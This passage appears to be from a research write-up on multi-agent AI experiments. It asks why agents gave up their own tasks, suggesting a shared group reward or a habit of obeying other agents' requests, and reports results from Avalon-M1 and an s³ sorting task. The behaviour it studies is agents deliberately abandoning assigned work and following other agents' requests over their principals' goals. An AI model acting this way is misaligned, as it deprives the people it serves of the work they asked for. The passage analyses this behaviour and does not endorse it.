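One hypothesis is that the model had been trained in groups whose members each received the sum of the group's scores. Suppose each of five agents has a 30% chance of solving its own task. If one gives up and this raises the other four agents' chances by 10 percentage points each, the expected total gains 0.4 and loses 0.3, a net increase of 0.1. The summed reward therefore favours giving up, even though the agent would lose 0.3 under an individual reward. The evaluation had no shared score, so the agents would have been repeating behaviour learned in training.

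This hypothesis is untested, and it depends on details of the model's training that outsiders don't know. Even without a group reward, the agents may have learned to follow instructions they find in their surroundings, including requests from other agents. Or they may have learned that cooperation usually helps with hard tasks and kept cooperating when it no longer helped them. If a group reward was the cause, sacrifices should depend on how much an agent expects the group to gain, whereas if the agents were following instructions, they should depend on who asks and how insistently. The incident seems to include examples of both patterns.

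In tests of Avalon-M1, training with a collective reward did not steadily increase self-sacrifice. In one scenario, eight agents share a limited air supply, and two must leave so that the other six can survive. Some agents volunteered to leave at every stage of training that Zarov and colleagues tested, and unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. But at step 200, too few agents left in 2 of 30 runs, and the air ran out. In another game, where cooperation pays off only if enough agents join in, the share that cooperated fell from 98% to 56%. Their reasoning increasingly favoured the safe payoff, much like players' choices in the penalty game.

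These tests had no comparison model trained on individual rewards. The s³ sorting task had one, and the team reward kept its agents sharing information, while individual rewards led many to stop. However, sending a number takes an agent only a few tokens, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its own score.
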